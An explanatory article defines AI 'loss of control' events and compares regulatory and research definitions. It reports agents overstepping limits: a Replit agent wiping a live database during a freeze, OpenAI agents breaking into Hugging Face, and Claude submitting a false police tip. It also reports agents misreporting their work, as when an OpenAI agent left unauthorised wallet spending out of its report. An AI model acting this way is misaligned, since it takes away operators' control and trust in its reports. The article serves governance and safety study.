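# AI loss of control events: what they are, examples, and how they differ from ordinary software failures

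## What does it mean to control an AI system?

A loss of control event occurs when an AI system takes significant actions that its operators neither instructed nor wanted, breaching limits they had set or relied on. In more serious cases, the operators also cannot stop or contain the system in time. These events drew wide attention in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

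The phrase "loss of control" presupposes that somebody had control to begin with. In the everyday sense, controlling something means seeing accurately what it is doing and being able to correct it. The legal scholar Li Qiang starts from that sense in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). He finds two sides to losing control: a system may depart from the rules or from human intentions, and people may lose the ability to manage it. Either can happen without the other because of how these systems work.

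### How an AI agent works

Most of the systems at issue are AI agents. An agent is an AI model that is connected to tools and chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), describes the usual parts. An agent has at least one generative model and "scaffolding software", ordinary code that equips the model with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a recent executive order told federal bodies to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) Many agents also have a memory and access to outside data, according to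 TechInformed's account of guidance that cybersecurity agencies in five countries issued in May 2026.

The model in such a system typically takes in text and produces text. The scaffolding sends it the operator's task in ordinary language, a description of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a request for an action, such as looking up an order or sending an email. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and sends everything back to the model, which uses it to produce the next request. This loop runs until the model signals that it has finished, the scaffolding reaches a preset limit, or a person steps in.

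Suppose a firm that sells kitchen equipment uses an agent to manage its deliveries. In the morning the dispatcher types, "Get today's orders to customers on time and keep outside carriers under £2,000." The agent finds 140 orders, checks the vans, learns that one of the six is in the garage, books an outside carrier for the northern route and writes to the customers whose delivery slots have moved. The instruction mentioned none of these steps. The agent worked out each one from the result of the step before.

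A chatbot answers and then waits. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* that the defining feature of agents is that they keep working after the user has walked away to shower or sleep. This is why people buy agents, but it also means that a mistake can reach customers, carriers and bank accounts before anybody reads about it.

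### Why the code does not settle the next action

In a conventional delivery program, a programmer writes the rule for a broken van, and another programmer can read it and say what the program will do. An agent's scaffolding contains code of this kind, but the model, a neural network, chooses the action. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes a network's parameters, or "weights", as a "gigantic assemblage of numbers". Developers run a training procedure that gradually adjusts these numbers, rather than setting them by hand. At first, the adjustments make the model better at predicting text from a very large collection.

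A later stage, post-training, adjusts the numbers again, for instance to make the model better at particular kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability improvements increasingly come from this stage. When developers reward success at tasks, a model tends to repeat the kinds of actions that succeeded before. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* bases its explanation of the July break-in on this mechanism. If the delivery agent has anything like a rule for broken vans, nobody wrote it down, and it is spread over an enormous quantity of numbers. A person cannot tell from the code that runs the model whether the agent will hire a carrier, because that code only sets out how the computer multiplies the numbers together.

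Randomness adds to the difficulty. A language model generally computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and software then picks the text at random according to those probabilities. The same agent, with the same orders and the same broken van, may therefore hire a carrier one day and redraw the routes the next. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise say that these incidents go beyond established cybersecurity practice because of agents' "nondeterministic nature" and their capacity to act on their own.

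Randomness is probably the smaller part of the problem. An operator can often reduce or remove it, but would still have to run the model to find out what it does in a given situation. Testing shows how an agent tends to behave in the situations that testers thought of, but it doesn't prove how the agent will behave in others. A UN scientific panel wrote in a preliminary report, covered by The Citizen in *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

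### Directing, limiting and stopping

Nobody can tell from an agent's code what it will do next, so people need other ways to control it. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, holds that control is lost when people cannot count on being able to "direct, constrain or stop" a system that acts on its own. Control therefore means being able to rely on all three abilities. A firm with parcels on the road will also want to be able to undo what the system has done. These abilities belong to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system, gives it its task and sets its limits. Here the operator is the delivery firm, acting through its dispatcher.

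Directing a system means getting it to do what the operator intends, even where that differs from the literal order, and to change course when told. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Under explicit control, the system does exactly what the order says. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what people probably want. Under delegated control, it does whatever it believes people would approve of, without waiting for orders.

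Suppose the dispatcher types "Get every parcel out of the warehouse by six". An agent that takes her literally may load each parcel into whichever van has room, so that by six the warehouse is empty but half the parcels are on the wrong route. The dispatcher's limits on the agent still work, since it has kept to its budget and used only the systems it was allowed to use. She can also stop it and call the vans back when she notices the mistake. Her direction of the agent failed, because it followed the wording of her instruction but didn't do what she meant.

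The obvious solution is to let the agent interpret its orders. Yampolskiy argues that the more room a system has to decide what an order means, the less the person giving the order can predict what the system will do. Uuk and colleagues say loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They write from the standpoint of the company that builds the model. The delivery firm has less control than that company, since it did not train the model and usually cannot retrain it. It can only instruct the agent and limit what the agent is able to do.

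Those limits take two forms. The task scope is the set of actions, systems and data that the operator means the agent to use for a task, whether stated or implied. A permission is something the software lets the agent do, such as open a certain database, spend up to a certain amount or write to certain people. The two seldom match. For example, strangers' bookings are outside the task scope, though the dispatcher would never think to say so, and the carrier's website may not prevent the agent from touching them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to limit an agent's access to what its tasks require and to write the bounds of the task into its instructions. They also tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses in whatever controls the operators build.

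Suppose the agent is one van short, so it cancels another company's booking with the carrier and takes the slot. The agent has exceeded its limits, but the dispatcher's other forms of control still work. It is still pursuing her goal, and it will put a hospital's order first if she tells it to. She can halt it, and the carrier can reinstate the booking. Direction arguably failed too, because an agent that understood her intentions would have left the booking alone. That argument has some force when a limit is unstated, because the agent has to infer it, so limiting the agent and directing it overlap. The two are much easier to distinguish when the limit is written down, as the £2,000 limit is.

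In a real case much like the cancelled booking, an Australian man used an agent to get a place in a busy Pilates class, and the agent cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list, according to Anadolu. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the same episode.

During testing, developers often use a stricter limit called a sandbox, a computing environment that its builders intend to isolate from outside systems. The delivery firm could test its agent in a copy of the order system with fictitious customers and no connection to any real carrier. How well a sandbox isolates the agent depends on how well it was built.

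Stopping an agent is harder once it has delegated work. Suppose the dispatcher learns that the bridge to the north has closed. The agent has already confirmed slots to 80 northern customers, as she asked and within its budget, and a sub-agent on another machine is writing to the rest. When she presses stop, the main agent halts but the sub-agent keeps sending messages. Participants in the NIST workshop said that isolating one machine may not end an agent's activity, because the agent reaches many tools and connected services, ExecutiveGov reported. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that they also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

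Stopping the sub-agent does not give customers back the afternoon they took off work or recover the carrier's fee. A kill switch, such as the one India's central bank proposed for financial firms' models in June 2026, prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done. Whether an operator can undo an action depends mostly on the action. The dispatcher can redraw a route in a minute, but she cannot recover a deleted customer record without a backup. The five-country guidance of May 2026 therefore calls for organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in a passage that the software vendor TinyFish quotes.

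Operators have to notice that an agent has gone wrong before they can stop it, and they depend on the log, a running record of the agent's actions and their results, to do so. An engineer can often reproduce a fault in conventional software by rerunning the program, but an agent may act differently the second time, so the log may be the only evidence of what happened.

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the firm rates its agent by the share of parcels marked "delivered" on time, the agent can raise its rating by marking them before the van arrives. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A fraudster might write in an order's delivery notes that all parcels for the street should go to a different address. The model receives the dispatcher's words and the fraudster's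 words as text in the same record, and may not distinguish between them.

An operator can have more or less of each ability. If the dispatcher has to approve every booking, she keeps more control but the firm saves less labour. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) defends such a middle position, in which the balance of benefit and risk depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its tasks and the role people play. Control is distinct from alignment, which means pursuing the objectives the developers intend. Uuk and colleagues hold that an aligned system would stay controllable, and that a misaligned one might still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. For example, a delivery agent with terrible judgement does little damage if it can only draft plans for the dispatcher to read.

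### Two uses of the phrase

For most of its history, the term "loss of control" referred to a future catastrophe. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 traced the concern to the early days of computer science and cited Alan Turing. It described a passive route, in which people stop overseeing systems that have become too fast, too opaque or too trusted, and an active route, in which systems undermine human control. According to the briefing, experts agreed that AI systems at the time could not do this actively. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, quoted in the Tsinghua glossary, describes a system that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked the risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and its *'Warning shots' for AI* describes a possible global catastrophe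 and permanent human disempowerment.

The newer use of "loss of control" refers to individual events. Speaking of the OpenAI agents, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening", the Hindustan Times reported. This usage predates the summer's events. In July 2025, at the British government's request, RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on preparing for "loss of control incidents". Definitions differ on what counts as one such event.

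Stix and colleagues (2025), whose scheme Uuk and colleagues summarise, put both uses on one scale. They grade cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both. "Bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, while "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The cancelled carrier booking would be a deviation, and the older literature mostly discusses strict loss of control.

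Because small incidents and a severe loss of control share a name, people can easily mistake the first for the start of the second. Thickstun warned Anadolu against treating every incident as "rogue AI", and said that the scenario of machines racing beyond human control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more worried, but it too distinguished what the July incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

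## What counts as a loss of control event?

Researchers, legislators and government agencies have all defined loss of control, and their definitions differ most on small events. Some include an agent overstepping a written limit for ten minutes, while others include only events that leave people with no clear way to regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a common definition in writing on AI but found none, and got little help from industries that have used the phrase for longer. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

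Some of the disagreement arises because the texts have different purposes. California needed to define which incidents companies must report, the EU wanted developers to assess risks before anything went wrong, and RAND was helping governments plan for emergencies. A sensible threshold for triggering an emergency plan would be a poor rule for deciding which incidents to log.

An invented case shows the differences. The dispatcher at the delivery firm asks her agent to delete duplicate customer records but leave closed accounts alone, because the accountant needs them. The agent deletes 3,000 closed accounts anyway. She notices after ten minutes and stops it, and an engineer restores the records from a backup by evening. Nobody is injured, and the firm loses about $5,000 in staff time. The agent runs on one of the largest models, so no law excludes it for being too small.

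### The US agencies' definition

NIST, NSA and CISA give the most detailed definition of a single event, which they call an "SI control incident". They published it on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review. An incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits either to define the task's scope or to keep people able to oversee the agent.

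An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An agent that obeys text planted by a fraudster therefore counts as instructed. Almost everything an agent does is uninstructed in this sense, so the definition relies mainly on limits to identify loss of control events. For example, the dispatcher asked for on-time deliveries but never told the agent to hire a carrier for the northern route. That booking was fine because it stayed within her limits, whereas deleting the closed accounts crossed one.

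Some serious misunderstandings are therefore not control incidents. The agent that emptied the warehouse by loading half the parcels into the wrong vans followed its instruction, and the dispatcher would struggle to name a limit it broke.

Implicit limits are harder to apply than explicit ones because an operator may discover one only after the agent has crossed it, and reasonable people may then disagree about whether it existed. The agencies still had good reason to include them, since no operator can list everything an agent should leave alone. The limit also has to be the operator's own. If a delivery firm's agent breaks a carrier's terms of use and the firm doesn't mind, the carrier has a grievance, but the firm probably hasn't had a control incident.

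The agencies use "significant" to describe the action but do not define it. They say an incident may occur during development or testing, and may occur without affecting anybody outside the organisation. They also say severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. They leave a common severity score for future work and advise each organisation to write its own criteria for now. A company that would rather not report an embarrassing incident therefore has some room to decide that it was not significant.

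An incident can count as a loss of control event even if human error contributed to it. The agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness somebody introduced by mistake, as well as agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. If an engineer had carelessly given the delivery agent permission to delete closed accounts, the deletion would still count.

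NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. An agent that spends money it was told not to spend may cause only a control incident.

A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the database had rejected the agent's deletion requests, the firm would have had a near-miss. "Reasonably foreseeable" covers more than "imminent" does. It might include an engineer's discovery that the agent had access to the closed accounts for a week without needing it, although people could argue about whether that is an occurrence at all.

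The document is voluntary, but an article by lawyers in National Law Review predicts that the document's definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in lawsuits.

### A very wide bill and two narrow laws

The widest definition is in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists seven ways for an AI system to enter a "loss-of-control scenario", and any one is enough. The system might:

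- behave contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviate from rules that its designers or operators established;
- alter operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operate beyond its intended scope;
- pursue goals other than the intended ones;
- subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behave unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last item mentions harm, and the list has no equivalent of the word "significant". Read literally, the bill would count it as a loss-of-control scenario when a chatbot writes 140 words after its user asked for 100, because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test very large models to see how likely such incidents are. Testers can ignore trivial results, so the broad definition matters less there, but it would be nearly useless for counting events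 in the world.

California's legislators set a much higher bar in SB 53, which they passed in 2025. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury" as one type of "critical safety incident". It does not define loss of control itself. Developers of the largest models must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

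Another type is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The model's conduct in that incident may consist of evading the control of its developer or user. There is a large gap between these two provisions. For example, an agent that destroyed $900 million worth of company records without injuring anyone would meet neither.

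The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one signed. It repeats California's types of incident almost word for word but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

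### Definitions based on people's ability to regain control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which Stix and colleagues quote, describes a risk rather than an event. The risk is that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This description depends heavily on the meaning of "reliably". If an agent disobeys one clear instruction, its operator has some reason to say she cannot reliably direct it, even if she can shut it down at any time. The UN scientific panel's test is similarly whether people can count on being able to direct, constrain or stop a system.

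On this reading, the Code already covers some events that have happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They don't think the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, for two reasons. The Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be capable of spreading at scale. They also say that researchers who describe loss of control in any detail describe much larger disasters. The first reason is stronger because it comes from the Code itself, while the second depends on a literature review with important limits.

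The 2025 International AI Safety Report used a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The dispatcher shut down the delivery agent with one click, so the account deletions come nowhere near meeting it. Stix and colleagues doubt that any system on the market in 2025 could have met this definition.

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) requires that human oversight fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and that the consequences be unintended and "potentially catastrophic". Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, a government can act before a catastrophe happens, but somebody has to judge, probably in a hurry, how bad things could become.

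The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published its definition five months before the Hugging Face break-in. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a "hypothetical state" in which a system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. It is unclear whether the operator must have lost all three abilities or only one. In the paper's summary, "revert" means undoing the outcomes, but in its introduction it means returning the system to an earlier safe state. Suppose the delivery firm had no backup. The dispatcher could reset the agent in a minute but could never recover the closed accounts, so the event could count as a loss of control under the summary's meaning but not under the introduction's.

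### IST's warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues pair their definition with a warning scale that rates the overall risk rather than individual events. The scale is based on a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would, in theory, suggest that loss of control is coming, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour.

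At level 0, nobody has observed any of these indicators. At level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments, or two indicators appearing together. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The scale also includes a point beyond which people cannot return systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

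The account deletion seems to belong at level 2, as an isolated incident in real use. However, the firm measured its harm at $5,000, and measurable harm is one of the criteria for level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't make clear how many of those criteria a case must meet. If one were enough, almost any accident with a measured financial cost would put the world at level 4, "severe", so they presumably intend something stricter. They take no position on which level applied when they wrote.

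### Apollo Research's three degrees

On Stix and colleagues' scale, severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing more damage and to halt any process it has already set off. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway. Persistence doesn't include how hard the damage is to repair, so an event in which an AI system permanently deletes records has low persistence if one click can stop it. Under IST's definition, by contrast, being unable to restore the records might count.

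A "deviation" is the mildest of the three degrees and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control can also be contained, though perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, and their main example is human extinction. They say the boundaries are approximate, and from then on they use "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees. They class the wiped database and the unwanted purchase as deviations, and the invented deletion would be one too.

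They drew these categories from scenarios in 130 works by academics, think tanks and government bodies, selecting passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, including those in the EU Code and the Senate bill, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two involved engineered pandemics, two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation.

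For about half of the 12, they took the cost from published estimates of similar disasters. For the rest they made rough calculations of their own. They converted each cost to a score between 0 and 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that a loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion, the cost of the worst scenarios, scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold rise in cost adds about seven points. The delivery firm's $5,000 scores 25. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, which scores 71.

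The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is at 62, or about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues took this figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, but used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. With the lower threshold, an AI incident that cost $500 million would count as bounded loss of control instead of a deviation.

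The 12 scenarios don't help to choose between these figures, because all of them cost $30 billion or more and would fit a boundary at $1 million as well as one at $20 billion. Stix and colleagues infer from the empty lower part of the graph that the term doesn't cover small events. But they had selected works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and then kept only those with a scenario detailed enough to estimate its cost. Few people write detailed scenarios about small events, such as an agent deleting some customer records. The absence of small events therefore mostly reflects what this literature is about, and is weak evidence about what the term ought to mean.

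Another problem is that Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately from severity, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. As a result, every point on the graph lies on a diagonal line, and the graph cannot show whether severity and persistence differ. They think the two are roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, though they acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect measure. An agent that copied itself onto thousands of computers while doing very little harm there would be highly persistent but not severe, and it would not fit any of the three degrees well.

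Requiring a dollar estimate also made some disasters more likely to be included than others. Stix and colleagues note that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to calculate, which may help explain why a third of the scenarios involve it. They excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, although it is among the outcomes that most worry people concerned about loss of control. The three degrees are still useful because they give people different terms for a deleted database and the end of humanity. But their dollar boundary is a choice, and the 12 scenarios do not support it over the alternatives.

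### The deleted accounts under each definition

The table applies each definition to the dispatcher's case and to a similar case with a different cause. In the second case, the agent's model correctly generates a request to delete each duplicate record, but a programmer's mistake in the ordinary code that carries out these requests makes it delete a closed account each time instead. The same 3,000 accounts disappear, and the dispatcher again stops the deletions after ten minutes. If the firm used no AI, none of the definitions would apply, because each one concerns an AI system, model or agent.

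| Definition | The agent deletes accounts it was told to leave alone | A bug in the agent's tools deletes the same accounts |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes, if the firm considers it significant | Arguable: the model chose correctly, but the agencies treat its scaffolding as part of the agent |
| Senate bill of 2025 | Yes, on several of the seven grounds | Probably yes: the system still acted contrary to its instructions |
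| EU Code of Practice | Yes on a literal reading; no on the narrower reading that Apollo prefers | Probably not: the model followed its directions |
| UN scientific panel | Arguable: she could stop it but may not be able to count on directing it | Arguable, if "the system" includes its tools |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | No: she regained control easily | No |
| California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | No: nobody was hurt | No |
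| Somani and colleagues at RAND | No: the possible consequences were not catastrophic | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at IST | No: she stopped it and the engineer restored the records | No |
| Stix and colleagues at Apollo | A deviation, which they do not call loss of control | At most a deviation |

The Senate bill's definition is too wide for identifying individual events, because it includes trivial disobedience and probably the bug. The EU Code's definition is also too wide if one failure to follow instructions is enough. The state laws, the 2025 safety report and the RAND and IST definitions are too narrow, because an agent could repeatedly ignore its operator's limits without meeting any of them. That doesn't make them bad definitions of a catastrophe. The US agencies' definition comes closest to a usable middle, if someone settles what "significant" means and whether a fault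 in the scaffolding counts.

### Three points of disagreement

Definitions of a loss of control event differ largely in whether a system only has to breach a limit or people must also have failed to stop it. NIST, NSA and CISA require only the breach. IST and the 2025 safety report require that people have lost their ability to respond, and RAND requires that oversight has failed in a way that could be catastrophic.

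*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military systems, avoids this choice by treating the two as separate findings. If an agent exceeds its authority, that is a boundary violation. Operational control has failed only if the responsible people could not contain the agent within the time the mission allowed. If the records are missing or unreliable, control is "unverified", and the organisation should reduce the agent's permissions until it knows more.

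In the invented case, the dispatcher's ten-minute response was quick enough because an engineer could restore the accounts by evening. If the agent had been sending irreversible payments, the firm might have lost everything in two minutes, and the same response would have been a failure of operational control.

The definitions also differ on harm. California and Illinois count an event as loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and RAND requires at least the possibility of catastrophe. The US agencies don't require any harm beyond the compromised limit. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) argues that waiting for confirmed harm is a mistake. It finds this weakness in both California's law and the EU AI Act's rules on reporting "serious incidents", which are separate from the Code of Practice.

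Gomez and colleagues argue mainly that a developer may see its model escape control but not see the resulting damage, which may occur on other companies' systems. If the law requires a report only when harm is known, the one organisation that saw the warning does not have to report it. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any occurrence of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill. Their proposed framework has eight criteria, which they tried out on ten incidents. Under one of these, loss of developer control triggers immediate escalation whether or not anybody has confirmed harm.

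The third disagreement is about intent and deception. The US agencies do not mention intent, so nobody has to establish why the agent deleted the accounts. The Senate bill treats deception as a separate kind of incident, which it calls "scheming behavior". The IST scheme treats deception as a warning sign. Stix and colleagues say that a plain malfunction could cause even a severe loss of control.

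California requires a developer to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if it causes no injury, and Illinois copied this rule. Gomez and colleagues identify it as the only one of California's triggers that doesn't require confirmed harm. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, happen outside any test designed to provoke it, and be aimed at the company that developed the model. If the delivery agent hid its deletions from the dispatcher, that would not qualify, because she is only a customer.

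Deception is a good reason to treat a loss of control event as more serious. For example, an agent that falsifies its log removes the evidence its operator needs to catch it next time. But the definition should not require proof of deception, because investigators can usually establish what an agent did long before they can establish why. Such a requirement would also exclude an agent that openly ignored every limit it had.

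### How high should the threshold be?

The best argument for a low threshold is that people can apply it while an event is still happening. Suppose an agent has been deleting records for ten minutes and the dispatcher's first attempt to stop it has failed. She can tell that the agent has crossed a limit, but not whether there is "no clear path to regaining control", because she hasn't tried other ways to stop it. High-threshold definitions are easiest to apply after an event is over, when they are least useful, and nobody could apply them after human extinction.

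Small events may also share a cause with larger ones. According to Gomez and colleagues, EU rules require financial firms to add together computer incidents with the same root cause. International aviation rules require investigations of near-misses without assigning blame. California's catastrophic-risk threshold concerns a "single incident", so a hundred small failures with one cause would not add up to a reportable event. Stix and colleagues concede that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", and that control may be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

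Supporters of a high threshold argue that if officials hear "loss of control" every time an agent deletes a database, they may conclude that the whole risk is exaggerated and stop listening. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that different degrees of loss of control need different legal duties and responses. Treating them alike could lead governments to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious ones. These are real drawbacks of a low threshold, and the confusion between individual incidents and the older idea of a global catastrophe suggests that some of them are already occurring.

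Most of that burden comes from responding to very different events in the same way, which a low threshold doesn't require. Gomez and colleagues sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that need only an alert, and those that need neither. They placed their one loss of control case, which involved an autonomous agent, in the alert-only group. A company could likewise log the deleted accounts as a low-severity control incident and reserve emergency measures for an agent it cannot stop.

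That arrangement depends on an agreed severity scale, which doesn't exist. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. More than a year later, NIST, NSA and CISA still list severity scores as future work. For now, two firms could have the same ten-minute deletion, apply the agencies' definition in good faith, and disagree about whether it was a control incident.

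## How do a system's actions come to differ from what its operators intended?

When people complain that an agent did something it shouldn't have, they may be comparing its action with what the operator wanted, what the instruction said, what the permissions allowed, or what was technically possible. These four often differ, so fixing a mismatch with one may leave a mismatch with another.

An AI system can take an action its operator has explicitly forbidden. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit, whose service lets people create programs by describing them in ordinary language. Lemkin declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that emptied the company's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives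 and a similar number of companies. Stix and colleagues classed the incident as a deviation.

Lemkin wanted his data left intact and told the agent so plainly. The weak point was the agent's permissions, which let it change the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate live data from development data. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's input, and no software enforced it.

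It is usually technically possible to do more than the permissions allow. For example, a flaw in a website may let a visitor run commands that the owner never meant to offer. In Lemkin's case the two were nearly the same, since ordinary access was enough to do the damage. Afterwards, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he then restored them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation protects the data even if a model doesn't follow its instructions, but it doesn't explain why this model generated the command. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked. That statement is weak evidence of the cause, because a model trained on human writing will readily produce the explanation a person might give.

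An agent can also go outside its task while staying within its permissions, as the delivery agent did when it cancelled another company's booking. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that had access to a wallet of test cryptocurrency but no authority to spend from it. The agent spent some anyway and left the spending out of its report.

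### Unstated limits, and stated ones

When an instruction leaves out a limit, the model's training determines how the model acts without one. Its actions may or may not stay within the limit the operator would have set.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a set of unintended actions by its Claude models, which it said had "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to interact with assorted web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*). On 18 July, the model opened a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders and submitted a message saying that it might have information about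 a case and had seen someone matching the description.

The model left the name and contact fields blank. A filter marked the tip as spam and it never reached investigators, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

Most people would say that "destructive" in that instruction covers a false witness statement in a murder case, but someone could read it as covering only acts such as deleting files. Anthropic established what the model sent and what the instructions left out. It is much less certain why the model invented a witness, and the company cautioned that a model's own explanations do not reliably reveal its motives.

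A system can break even a clearly written limit. In another of Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the model submitted the form anyway, having wrongly predicted that the website would then show another confirmation screen.

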